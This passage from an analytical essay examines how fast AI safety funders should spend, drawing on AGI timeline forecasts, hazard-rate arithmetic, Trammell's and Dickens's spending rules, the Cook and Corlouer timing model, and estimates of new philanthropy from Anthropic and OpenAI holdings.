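Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied that MacAskill's starting point was wrong because it treated every century as equally likely to be the most influential. He suggested giving more weight to early centuries, along the lines of Laplace's rule, under which something that hasn't happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for roughly 2,000 centuries, so the starting chance would be about one in 2,000, and the evidence would only need to be about 220 times likelier if this century is the most influential than if it isn't. That is still a high ratio, but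 evidence that strong is not unusual.

There are also reasons to expect influential times to come early. Humanity can go extinct or found a permanent world government only once, so only people who live before such an event can influence whether it happens. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, pointed out that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would need to fit several economies the size of today's into every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down or stop fairly soon by historical standards, so on any view the present belongs to a short and unusual period. Andreas Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and called his definition of an influential time ambiguous.

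A funder can avoid most of this dispute, because it only needs to know whether a dollar will do more good in the next five years than in the twenty after that. It can't hold money for a million centuries, so a one-in-a-million prior that this century is the most influential has almost no bearing on its choice. The argument from improving knowledge is relevant, however. If donors understand AI much better in 2032 and can still affect the decisions, money held until then could do more good.

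### What the newest forecasts date

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's forecasts as of 10 November. The longest come from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose results appear in Lee's (2026) comparison, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Metaculus forecasters fall in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that early in the year they gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. TechBullion gets the median of the 2023 survey wrong, but its 2033 figure is close to the October 2032 date on Metaculus's own list of AGI questions in late July.

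| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
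| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a long adversarial Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on tests of knowledge and programming | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 (Lee) | AI that outdoes top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also disagree with each other. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was two years later. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

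The group moved its dates forward mainly because of a report by METR, an independent nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, although human researchers were still in charge. The evidence is hard to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company redacted a lot. Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

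Other readers of the same report were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. From data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that the tasks it can complete in real work are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. METR's report covers only Anthropic, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less detail, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

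Recent forecasting records support the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed its panel months before METR published its report. These are good reasons to give 2050 less weight, but we can't tell from 18 months of results who is right about the 2040s.

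### From a median to a yearly chance

A funder deciding how much to grant this year needs a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. The simplest way to get one from a median is to assume that the rate never changes. If T is the number of years until the median date, then

h = ln 2 / T

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after t years is e^(−h × t), which is exactly one half when t equals T. The chance that it happens within a year is 1 − e^(−h).

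Suppose a funder in December 2026 uses medians of 1.5, 6 and 23.5 years. The 1.5 years is a rough figure for TED-AI. If the rate of arrival is constant, a 35–65% chance before 2028 implies a median of about 0.7 to 1.7 years, so 1.5 is towards the cautious end. The 6 and 23.5 years are the times until the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates, taking 2050 to mean mid-2050.

| Median (T) | h | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
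|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.462 | 37% | 75% |
| 6 years | 0.116 | 11% | 29% |
| 23.5 years | 0.029 | 3% | 8% |
| Equal weight on each | | 17% | 38% |

The funder should average the chances in the last two columns, not the medians or the values of h. Averaging the three medians gives 10.3 years, which implies only an 18% chance within three years. Averaging the three values of h gives a chance of about 46%, which is too high.

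The 38% is less sensitive to the shortest median than to the weights. Reducing that median from 1.5 years to one year would raise the result to 42%. A funder who gave the shortest forecast half the weight, Metaculus 30% and the expert panel 20% would get 48%. Swapping the weights on the shortest and longest forecasts would give 28%.

A constant rate fits the Metaculus forecast fairly well. If the median was seven years away at the start of 2026, the formula puts the 25% point 2.9 years away, near the start of 2029, which is close to what the forecasters said. A constant rate fits the AI Futures Project's forecast less well. That group expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, so the yearly chance in its forecast should rise at first.

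The table below uses the same calculation, with the equal-weight blend, to estimate for different lead times the chance that a grant takes effect before the event. The lead times are assumptions.

| Grant | Lead time | Last grant date if the event comes in June 2028 | In time if granted now | In time if granted two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power for an existing team | 3 months | March 2028 | 95% | 69% |
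| A new research group | 18 months | December 2026 | 77% | 59% |
| Doctoral scholarships | 5 years | June 2023 | 51% | 43% |

Doctoral scholarships make sense mainly if the slower forecasts are right. They have only a 10% chance of helping in time under the shortest median forecast, compared with 86% under the longest. A funder that gives most weight to 2027 should therefore favour existing teams, even if training new researchers would do more good per dollar given enough time.

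AI may shorten some lead times. People at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. These are informal reports from the company's own employees, and even if they are accurate, a new group still needs time to find staff, and an official still needs time to decide whom to trust.

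### Why quiet years lower the rate

If nothing happens for a year, the funder should lower its estimate for the next year. A quiet year is less likely under the forecast with the 1.5-year median than under the others, so that forecast loses weight. Each forecast's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the chance of a quiet year under that forecast, then scaled so that the weights add up to 100%.

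After one year without the event, the three forecasts' shares are proportional to 0.63, 0.89 and 0.97. The shortest forecast's share falls from 33% to 25%, and the chance of the event happening in the next year falls from 17% to 14%.

| Quiet years so far | Weight on 1.5-year median | Weight on 6-year median | Weight on 23.5-year median | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
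| 1 | 25% | 36% | 39% | 14% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% | 44% | 12% |
| 3 | 13% | 38% | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 7% | 37% | 57% | 8% |

Each forecast's rate is constant, so the blended rate falls only because the funder gradually learns which forecast to trust. A single forecaster can have a falling rate for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. After 2027, those figures imply a rate of only about 6% a year.

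A commenter asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data would make its forecasts more certain. The project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might make the forecasters less confident, because the remaining probability would spread over more of the later years. If that happened, a funder would face less danger in the coming year but would have to plan for a wider range of dates.

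The table applies only to years that really are quiet. If AI systems take over a large part of research in 2027 but none of the three events quite occurs, the funder should raise its estimate. It should also enter new medians whenever forecasters publish them, since these can change a lot within a year.

### What it costs to treat three events as one

The calculation treats TED-AI, the Metaculus question and the expert panel's AGI as one event with three possible dates, but these are separate events. An AI could outperform every human expert at desk work and still fail to assemble the model car that Metaculus requires. It could also do everything on the expert panel's list at ten times the cost of human labour, which wouldn't meet the panel's definition. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore exists because the forecasters are dating different events, and the 38% isn't the chance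 of any event that a funder could watch for.

This also makes the update after a quiet year too confident. The absence of TED-AI in 2027 would be evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, but it wouldn't show that the expert panel is right about its own event. Common definitions wouldn't remove all of the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

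The forecasts also depend on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a funder sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent TED-AI for three years, the 75% in the first row falls to 53% and the blend falls to 30%. The expert panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which its median member thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, and the yearly rate is about 2% instead of 3%.

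Funders would do better to choose a separate event for dating each grant. A funder supporting research on how to supervise AI researchers should use the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, then estimate how long before that date a company would choose its supervision methods. A funder concerned with unemployment should start from when employers will replace workers with AI, and could reasonably allow for a delay of several years after AGI. Even if these two funders agree on every forecast, the last dates when their grants would be useful might be a decade apart.

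## Setting a yearly spending rate

The value of holding a dollar depends on how much else the fund will be granting when it spends that dollar, so a funder setting a yearly budget has to plan all the years together. In the simplest case, the best plan is to grant the same share of the fund's capital each year.

### A rule for a patient funder

The Oxford economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives that share for a funder who pays for a cause alone:

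spending rate = r − (r − δ)/η

- r is the yearly return on the investments, after inflation.
- δ is the discount rate, the yearly fall in how much the funder counts a future benefit. For a funder who cares equally about people at every date, it includes only hazards, such as the chance that money stops being useful.
- η measures diminishing returns. If a fund doubles its grants in a year, the last dollar does a quarter as much good when η is 2, half as much when η is 1, and 71% as much when η is 0.5.

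The test for a single dollar applies here too. On the best plan, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. Suppose r is 8%, δ is 2% and η is 2. A held dollar earns 8% but loses 2% to hazards, so holding gains about 6% a year. To cancel that gain, the last dollar granted must do about 6% less good each year. With η at 2, this happens if grants grow by 3% a year. The funder must therefore reinvest 3 points of the 8% return so that the fund grows as fast as its grants, and can spend the other 5%.

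Adding a 15% yearly hazard that AI makes the money useless raises δ to 17%. The median date for that event is then about 4.6 years away. Holding loses about 9% a year, so grants should shrink by 4.5% a year, and the spending rate rises to 12.5%. A $100 million fund would initially grant at a rate of $12.5 million a year instead of $5 million, and after ten years it would have about $64 million left instead of $135 million.

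A higher return can push the rate in either direction. The table keeps δ at 17%.

| η | Spending rate if r = 8% | Spending rate if r = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 22% |

A higher return makes the fund richer, so the funder can spend more today, but it also increases the reward for waiting. When η is above 1, large grants in later years would do little extra good, so the funder spends some of the gain now. Waiting becomes more attractive when η is below 1, because the funder can still use large sums well in later years.

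The formula can also give a negative spending rate, such as −4% when r is 8%, δ is 2% and η is 0.5. Trammell shows that no best plan exists in such a case, because lowering any positive spending rate improves the plan, but never spending anything is the worst plan. A funder who gets this result should probably doubt the inputs, since no fund can earn 8% forever or find good uses for unlimited money.

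### What belongs in the discount rate

Michael Dickens, who has built several models of when to donate, traces the rule to the economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 work. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, he includes four things in δ: events that make all money worthless, loss of the donor's own money, value drift, and changes in how much good the best grants do.

Dickens's estimates from 2020 are rough but give a sense of scale. Governments in two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, took over private assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018, a rate of about 0.05% a year. Trammell's quick look at long-lived foundations suggested that about 0.5% a year lost either their money or their purpose. Individual donors seem to abandon their commitments at a rate of about 10% a year. For AI, Dickens got between 0.1% and 3% a year, based partly on a forecast of AGI in 2043.

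An individual donor who earns 8% a year, has an η of 2, and faces a yearly hazard of 10% from value drift and 2% from other causes should give away 10% a year. Dickens suggests that such a donor could instead transfer the money to a long-lived institution, which would lower the hazard without requiring early grants.

Partial losses belong in r, because they reduce the return without ending the fund. The yearly chance of AGI should count toward δ only to the extent that AGI would make the fund's money useless. A funder who puts the yearly chance of AGI at 12%, and the chance that AGI would make its money useless at 50%, should add 6 percentage points to δ.

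Trammell measures how bad a wrong rate is by the share of the budget a funder would give up to avoid it. In the example with the AI hazard, spending 5% a year instead of 12.5% is as bad as losing 36% of the fund, while spending 9% or 16% is as bad as losing 8%. A funder should therefore worry about being wrong by a factor of two or more, but needn't spend long choosing between 11% and 13%.

### When the hazard falls over time

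The rule assumes that the hazard stays the same forever, but a funder who is unsure about timelines should lower their estimate of it after each year that passes without the event. Dickens finds that the funder should spend more while δ is high and less as it falls. How much more depends on the model. In one of his examples, the first-year spending rate is barely above the long-run rate, while in one of Trammell's models the spending rate can equal the current discount rate.

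When η equals 1, the best rate this year is one divided by the expected number of years for which money will stay useful. The table applies this formula to three constant-hazard forecasts, with medians of 1.5, 6 and 23.5 years, and adds 2% a year for other hazards. These rates assume that money stops being useful when the forecast event happens.

| Median | Expected useful years | Best spending rate |
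|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2.1 | 48% |
| 6 years | 7.4 | 14% |
| 23.5 years | 20.2 | 5% |
| Equal weight on each | 9.9 | 10% |

The funder should average the useful years across the three forecasts, then divide 1 by that average to get the spending rate. Averaging the three rates instead would give 22%, which is far too high. At that rate, the fund would have little left if the longest forecast turned out to be right, and that forecast contains most of the years in which the money could be useful. After three quiet years, the expected useful life would rise to about 13 years, and the spending rate would fall to about 8%.

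With an 8% return, the first-year spending rate is about 9% if η is 2 and about 11% if η is 0.7, so η matters less here than it did when the hazard was fixed. The rate depends more on how the forecasts are weighted. With η at 1, it is 14% if the shortest forecast gets 50% of the weight and the longest gets 20%, and 8% if those two weights are swapped.

### Patient and impatient funders together

Most of Trammell's paper concerns two funders who support the same cause but discount the future differently. Suppose they have equal funds that earn 8%, η is 2, and their discount rates are 10% and 2%. If each were the cause's only funder, the impatient one would spend 9% of its money a year and the patient one 5%. When both support the cause, the impatient funder makes all the grants until its money runs out after nine years, and then the patient one starts.

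This happens because the patient funder thinks the cause is getting too much money now and will get too little later. The impatient funder gains from moving first, since it can spend quickly knowing that the patient funder will cover the later years. If the patient funder had only a tenth as much money as the impatient one, it would wait about 29 years.

Trammell uses this result to criticise proposals for a legal minimum payout from donor-advised funds. For a very small patient funder in a field of impatient ones, a minimum payout can be almost as bad as losing the whole fund. An earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), concluded that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

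Waiting is harder to defend when the cause has a deadline. If both funders in the example also faced the 15% AI hazard, the patient one would wait 4.4 years, with a 48% chance that the deadline would pass before it made a grant. Waiting is still the best choice under the model's assumption that the impatient funder's grants are just as good as the patient funder's.

### A model built for AI safety

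The Ramsey rule assumes that each year's grants do their good in that year. But AI safety research may do most of its good when AGI arrives, and its value then depends on everything the funder has paid for up to that point. The rule also takes the hazard as given, whereas an AI safety funder is trying to reduce it. In Dickens's *Giving now vs later for existential risk*, spending can reduce the risk of extinction, but the model allows grants on only two dates, now and 100 years from now. Even *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for holding money, accepts that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

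The most detailed attempt to set a yearly spending rate is *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). It models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Users of the model can define "well", for example as AGI not causing an existential catastrophe. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence, meaning some control over how AI companies and governments develop AGI.

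**Money.** The fund M earns a return r and pays for research, x_R, and influence, x_I:

dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

The fund starts with $4 billion in 2022. Its return starts at 20% a year, partly because new donors were joining, and falls towards 8.5%.

**Research.** With the default inputs, the stock of research R changes by

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

Doubling the research budget makes the stock grow only 1.23 times as fast, before losses. About 3% of the stock becomes obsolete each year. The choice of 3% is optimistic, since Cook guessed that 1% to 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful in 2050, but losing 3% a year for 28 years leaves about 43%.

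**Influence.** The stock of influence I changes by

dI/dt = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Existing influence makes it easier to gain more, but half of it disappears in 2.8 years without new spending. The factor c falls as more people compete for influence. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much. The published equation subtracts a constant that the appendix sets at −0.25, which would make influence grow by itself, but the stated half-life shows that influence is meant to shrink without new spending.

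The model combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness, S. Each can partly replace the other, but a fund with a lot of research and almost no influence remains poorly prepared.

**Success.** If AGI arrives at a given time, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l × (S − S0)))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve. S0 is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l controls how steep the curve is. One equation on the Center on Long-Term Risk's page leaves out the division, giving 1 + e^(−l × (S − S0)). That can't be the probability of success, because it is always above 1 and falls as preparedness rises.

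Cook and Corlouer define three levels of difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 and by the steepness of the curve. The last column follows from those two inputs.

| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Steepness (l) | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

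The funder has to add about 12 times as much preparedness in the hard case as in the easy one. This ratio is meaningful even though the units have no meaning outside the model.

**Timelines.** The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model considers every possible date:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

For each date, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then, p(t), by the chance of success given the preparedness built up by then. It discounts later dates by 2% a year (d) to account for the risk of other catastrophes, then adds up the results. The best spending plan is the one with the highest total.

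Suppose AGI could arrive only in 2030 or 2040, and ignore the discount. A fast spending plan has a 30% chance of success if AGI arrives in 2030 and 35% if it arrives in 2040, while a slow plan has 12% and 60%. If the two dates are equally likely, the slow plan is better, at 36% against 32.5%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in 2030, the fast plan is better, at 31% against about 22%.

The model can include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI arrives when the funder knows the exact arrival date and can spend part of the remaining money. The main results assume no alarm. When Cook and Corlouer added one that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months, the model's total rose by 36%. An alarm that let it spend 20% over a year raised the total by 56%.

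They had expected late money to be much less effective, because only a few researchers inside the leading company might have the access needed to do useful work. Surprisingly, the alarm also increased the best spending rate before it. They speculated that late money acts like a larger starting fund, which lets funders aim directly for the steep part of the success curve.

### What the model recommends

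The table gives the approximate average spending rate for 2022–2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in the model's total compared with spending 4% of capital every year.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Every rate is higher than 3%, the most the AI risk community was spending, according to Cook and Corlouer. Research and influence each get about half of the money.

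Shorter timelines always raise the rate, but the effect of difficulty depends on the timeline. A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median AGI date is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. One likely reason for the slower spending is that a fund far down the success curve has to grow to reach the steep part, and it has time to do so only if AGI comes late. The highest rate also doesn't bring the largest gain. In the hard case with a 2030 median, spending 35% a year raises the chance of success from 10% to only about 11%.

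Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For the hard case with a 2050 median, the text gives 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. For the hard case with a 2040 median, it gives both 8% and 6%. In the medium case with a 2040 median, the text puts the best plan about 30% ahead of a constant 4%, but the table gives 14.9%. The appendix lists a default steepness of 0.15, while the medium case uses 0.10. These inconsistencies don't change the general pattern, but a funder shouldn't treat any single figure as precise.

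Making the fund ten times as large roughly doubled the total, and halving the fund reduced the total by about 31%. A richer funder should spend a larger share of its capital each year, while a poorer one should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

The model rarely supports the argument that a funder should save even if AGI is probably near, because only a late arrival leaves enough time to succeed. The argument holds in an example from Cook and Corlouer where the current chance of success is 0.1%, other hazards are low, and research can largely replace influence. They also found that even with a median AGI arrival date of 2050, a funder should spend quickly if influence is essential and soon becomes expensive.

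In November 2022, Cook added a version that draws nearly all inputs at random from plausible ranges. The best fixed rate across these draws was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than the 12% in the middle case, but still above the community's rate. They come from a small number of samples and allow for spending after a fire alarm. A fixed rate has to work in every future, including those where AGI is decades away, so a funder who can revise its plan each year has less reason to be that cautious.

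A second model separates capacity that grows, such as skilled people and trust, from direct work that loses about 40% of its value each year. If the median forecast for transformative AI is 2030, the funder should use 5–10% of its capacity each year on direct work, and at most about 3% if the median is later. These rates are consistent with the higher ones in the main model because spending on training or trust counts here as building capacity.

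### Whether leftover money is worth anything

Dickens built a separate model for AI safety that gives much lower rates. In the model, all donors act together and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI is friendly if they have funded enough research by the time it arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough.

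If the median forecast for AGI's arrival is about 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at around 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Dickens's model and Cook and Corlouer's differ mainly in how they value money left over after AGI arrives. Dickens assumes that if AGI is friendly, donors can use the remaining money to do more good, so spending on safety gives up some of that later good even when it reduces the risk. Cook and Corlouer's model gives leftover money no value. An earlier version of Dickens's model did the same, and its spending schedule used a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it.

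Dickens's model also differs in that it has no separate stock of influence and its research doesn't become obsolete. It assumes that money turns into research immediately, at any scale, which makes it safer to hold money until late. Real research groups need time to hire, so this assumption probably makes his spending rates too low for a funder with short timelines.

A funder choosing between 5% and 30% should therefore ask what it would do with the money after AGI. If it would have a good use for it, such as helping people who have lost their jobs, the lower rates are easier to defend. But a funder whose reserve can pay only for AI safety has little reason to preserve capital for a world in which that problem is over.

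### How far to trust the numbers

The Cook and Corlouer model has around 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the defaults and reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His ranges are wide. The starting fund could be between $1 billion and $15 billion, and research spending could have weaker or much stronger diminishing returns than the default.

The model also keeps those returns fixed over time. In 2022, grantmakers were short of staff and large projects, so a sudden increase in spending might have achieved little. Money spent later could achieve more if funders first started new organisations and trained grantmakers. The model doesn't allow for harm from a very high spending rate either. One reader suggested that such a rate might, for example, give the community a reputation for waste.

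Spending can't change the date of AGI in the model, which therefore excludes any benefit from slowing development. Cook and Corlouer thought this mattered little if AGI arrives early, because there is less time to delay it. They considered the model's treatment of other people's research its biggest weakness. If academics or AI companies will solve much of the problem anyway, the funder's own schedule matters less. The model also leaves out AI systems that speed up safety research, which could make later spending much more productive.

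The solver isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, which weakens claims about exactly how much to spend. This matters less for the claim that the 2022 rate was too low, since any better plan is enough to support it.

After the model's release, Trammell commented that its approach was broadly right if one funder could direct the whole AI safety budget. But if separate funders respond to each other's decisions, the problem becomes a game and is much harder to solve. Cook replied that goals within the field were similar enough for the single-funder assumption to work reasonably well.

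Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes serious enough to make its numerical results unreliable. His main example was that the relative value of spending before and after a fire alarm depended on the unit of money, which should make no difference. The default exponent for research is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. For a $100 million grant measured in millions, these give 100^0.3 = 4.0 and 100^0.05 = 1.3, so the money appears to do more before the alarm. Measured in billions, the same grant gives 0.1^0.3 = 0.5 and 0.1^0.05 = 0.9, so it appears to do more after the alarm.

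Cook replied that this error didn't affect the main results, which had no spending after an alarm. He proposed correcting it by using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later returns by a constant. The version with random inputs uses the same returns before and after the alarm, so it should avoid the problem. But Cook hadn't yet worked through Trammell's other criticisms, and he later wrote that he hadn't recalculated the alarm results. The 36% and 56% gains from an alarm therefore deserve little weight.

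### Choosing a rate at the end of 2026

Several of the 2022 inputs are now badly out of date. The estimate of the starting fund counted Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, which was more than half of the donor wealth included. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. Anthropic's founders have since pledged $112 billion. If 15% of that went to AI safety, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed for their donors, it would add about $17 billion, or four times the model's starting fund. The model also assumes a smooth return that falls from 20% to 8.5%, which is a poor fit for a fund that holds shares in one AI company.

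The timelines need the most care because the 2030, 2040 and 2050 medians were 8, 18 and 28 years away when the paper came out. The Metaculus median is now about six years away, which is shorter than the shortest case in the table. The 2030 column now fits a funder who expects AGI in 2034, and a funder who expects it in 2030 has half as much time as in that column.

The result that shorter timelines call for faster spending has held up best. The Ramsey rule, both of Cook and Corlouer's models, and Dickens's model all support it, despite treating research and leftover money very differently. Funders were also plausibly spending too slowly in 2022 if leftover money has little value, but the estimates of how much faster spending would gain are unreliable. A rule of spending only the investment returns is not well supported either, because a fund's return doesn't measure how long its money will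 stay useful.

A fund that gives equal weight to the three forecasts and sees little use for its money afterwards could reasonably start by spending 10% a year, or $10 million in the first year for a $100 million fund. Moderate changes in the weights give rates between 8% and 14%. The funder should then spend less if the last proposals it funds fall below its funding bar, or more if it is turning away proposals well above that bar.

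A funder can also use the rule in reverse to check whether its current spending rate matches its beliefs. With η at 1, a fund that grants 3% a year is acting as if its money will stay useful for another 33 years. If its staff say that AGI will probably arrive before 2030 and make money useless, either the forecast or the budget is wrong. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $1 billion over a year, from holdings of about $167 billion, would imply that its money will stay useful for 167 years. This is weak evidence about its long-term plan, because a foundation that has only recently begun granting on this scale needs time to hire, but a rate that low would be much harder to defend in 2028.

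## Allowing for other donors' money

A spending rate calculated for one funder is right only if it accounts for other funders. The strongest teams attract the first money each year, whoever gives it. A donor who gives when the field is already well funded has to support weaker projects or give good ones more than they can use well.

A simple way to write this is

v = k / S^η

where v is the good that one more dollar does in a given year, S is everyone's total spending on the cause that year, and η measures diminishing returns. The factor k is larger when there are more good uses for money. If η is 1 and k doesn't change, doubling the total halves the good that the next dollar does.

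Suppose other donors will give a field $10 million this year and $40 million next year. Let η be 1 and ignore investment returns. A donor with $1 million should give it all this year, when an extra dollar does almost four times as much good as it would next year. A donor with $50 million should give $40 million this year and $10 million next year, which brings the total to $50 million in each year.

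But the other donors can also change their plans. If they hold back their $10 million because this year now looks well funded, the large donor should give its whole $50 million this year, and the totals will again be equal. If both sides try to fill the same gap, they will overfill it. Each donor's best timing therefore depends on what the others do, and donors who publish their budgets make it easier for everyone to time their giving well.

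### How much money may be coming

The best-known estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of money at the valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, at a valuation of $850 billion, came to about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders held roughly 13% of a company worth $900 billion and had pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion.
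- Anthropic's employees and the company's matching gifts added about $60 billion.

The total was about $370 billion. If the holders spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion, which is 6% of what Americans already give to charity. In Ransohoff's higher case, both valuations double and donors spend 15% a year, which would bring yearly giving to around $100 billion.

Later estimates have changed the components more than the total. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch estimate, puts employees' pledges at about $23 billion, the company's match at about $53 billion, and Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund at about $80 billion.

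| Pool | May 2026 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $167B, at the end of 2025 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $90B | $112B, at $83 a share |
| Anthropic employees and company match | $60B | $76B, at about $95 a share |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | $80B, at about $95 a share |
| Total | $370B | about $435B |

The later total is only a rough guide because it combines figures from different dates and at different share prices. Anthropic's own description is similar: the company says the pledges and the fund commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $300 billion.

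The yearly amount is much less certain than the total. In the Asterisk discussion, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thought $400 billion and 10% were both reasonable rough figures. He warned that they depend on two companies that could be volatile, and that the money could be slow to arrive in the early years. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich thought the estimate might be far too high or far too low. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. But donors who expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years have a strong reason to spend before then. Giving away 1.5% of Ransohoff's $370 billion would provide $5.6 billion a year, and giving away 20% would provide $74 billion.

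Only part of this will go to AI safety. The LessWrong post that estimated a 400-fold gain for a well-invested fund also estimated that philanthropists would give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. Giving had recently grown about 1.6-fold a year, and at that pace it would reach $6.6 billion in 2029. The post also guessed that about 7% of Anthropic's value would eventually go to good AI safety work, which would be $105 billion at the offering price.

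If giving keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, all donors will give a total of about $42 billion between 2026 and the end of 2031, less than half of what Anthropic's shareholders alone might provide. So either giving will grow much faster than that, or much of the money will still be unspent by then.

### When the new money can move

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). They closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). That drop cut the value of the founders' pledges from about $150 billion to $120 billion, a difference almost 19 times what philanthropists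 will give to AI safety this year.

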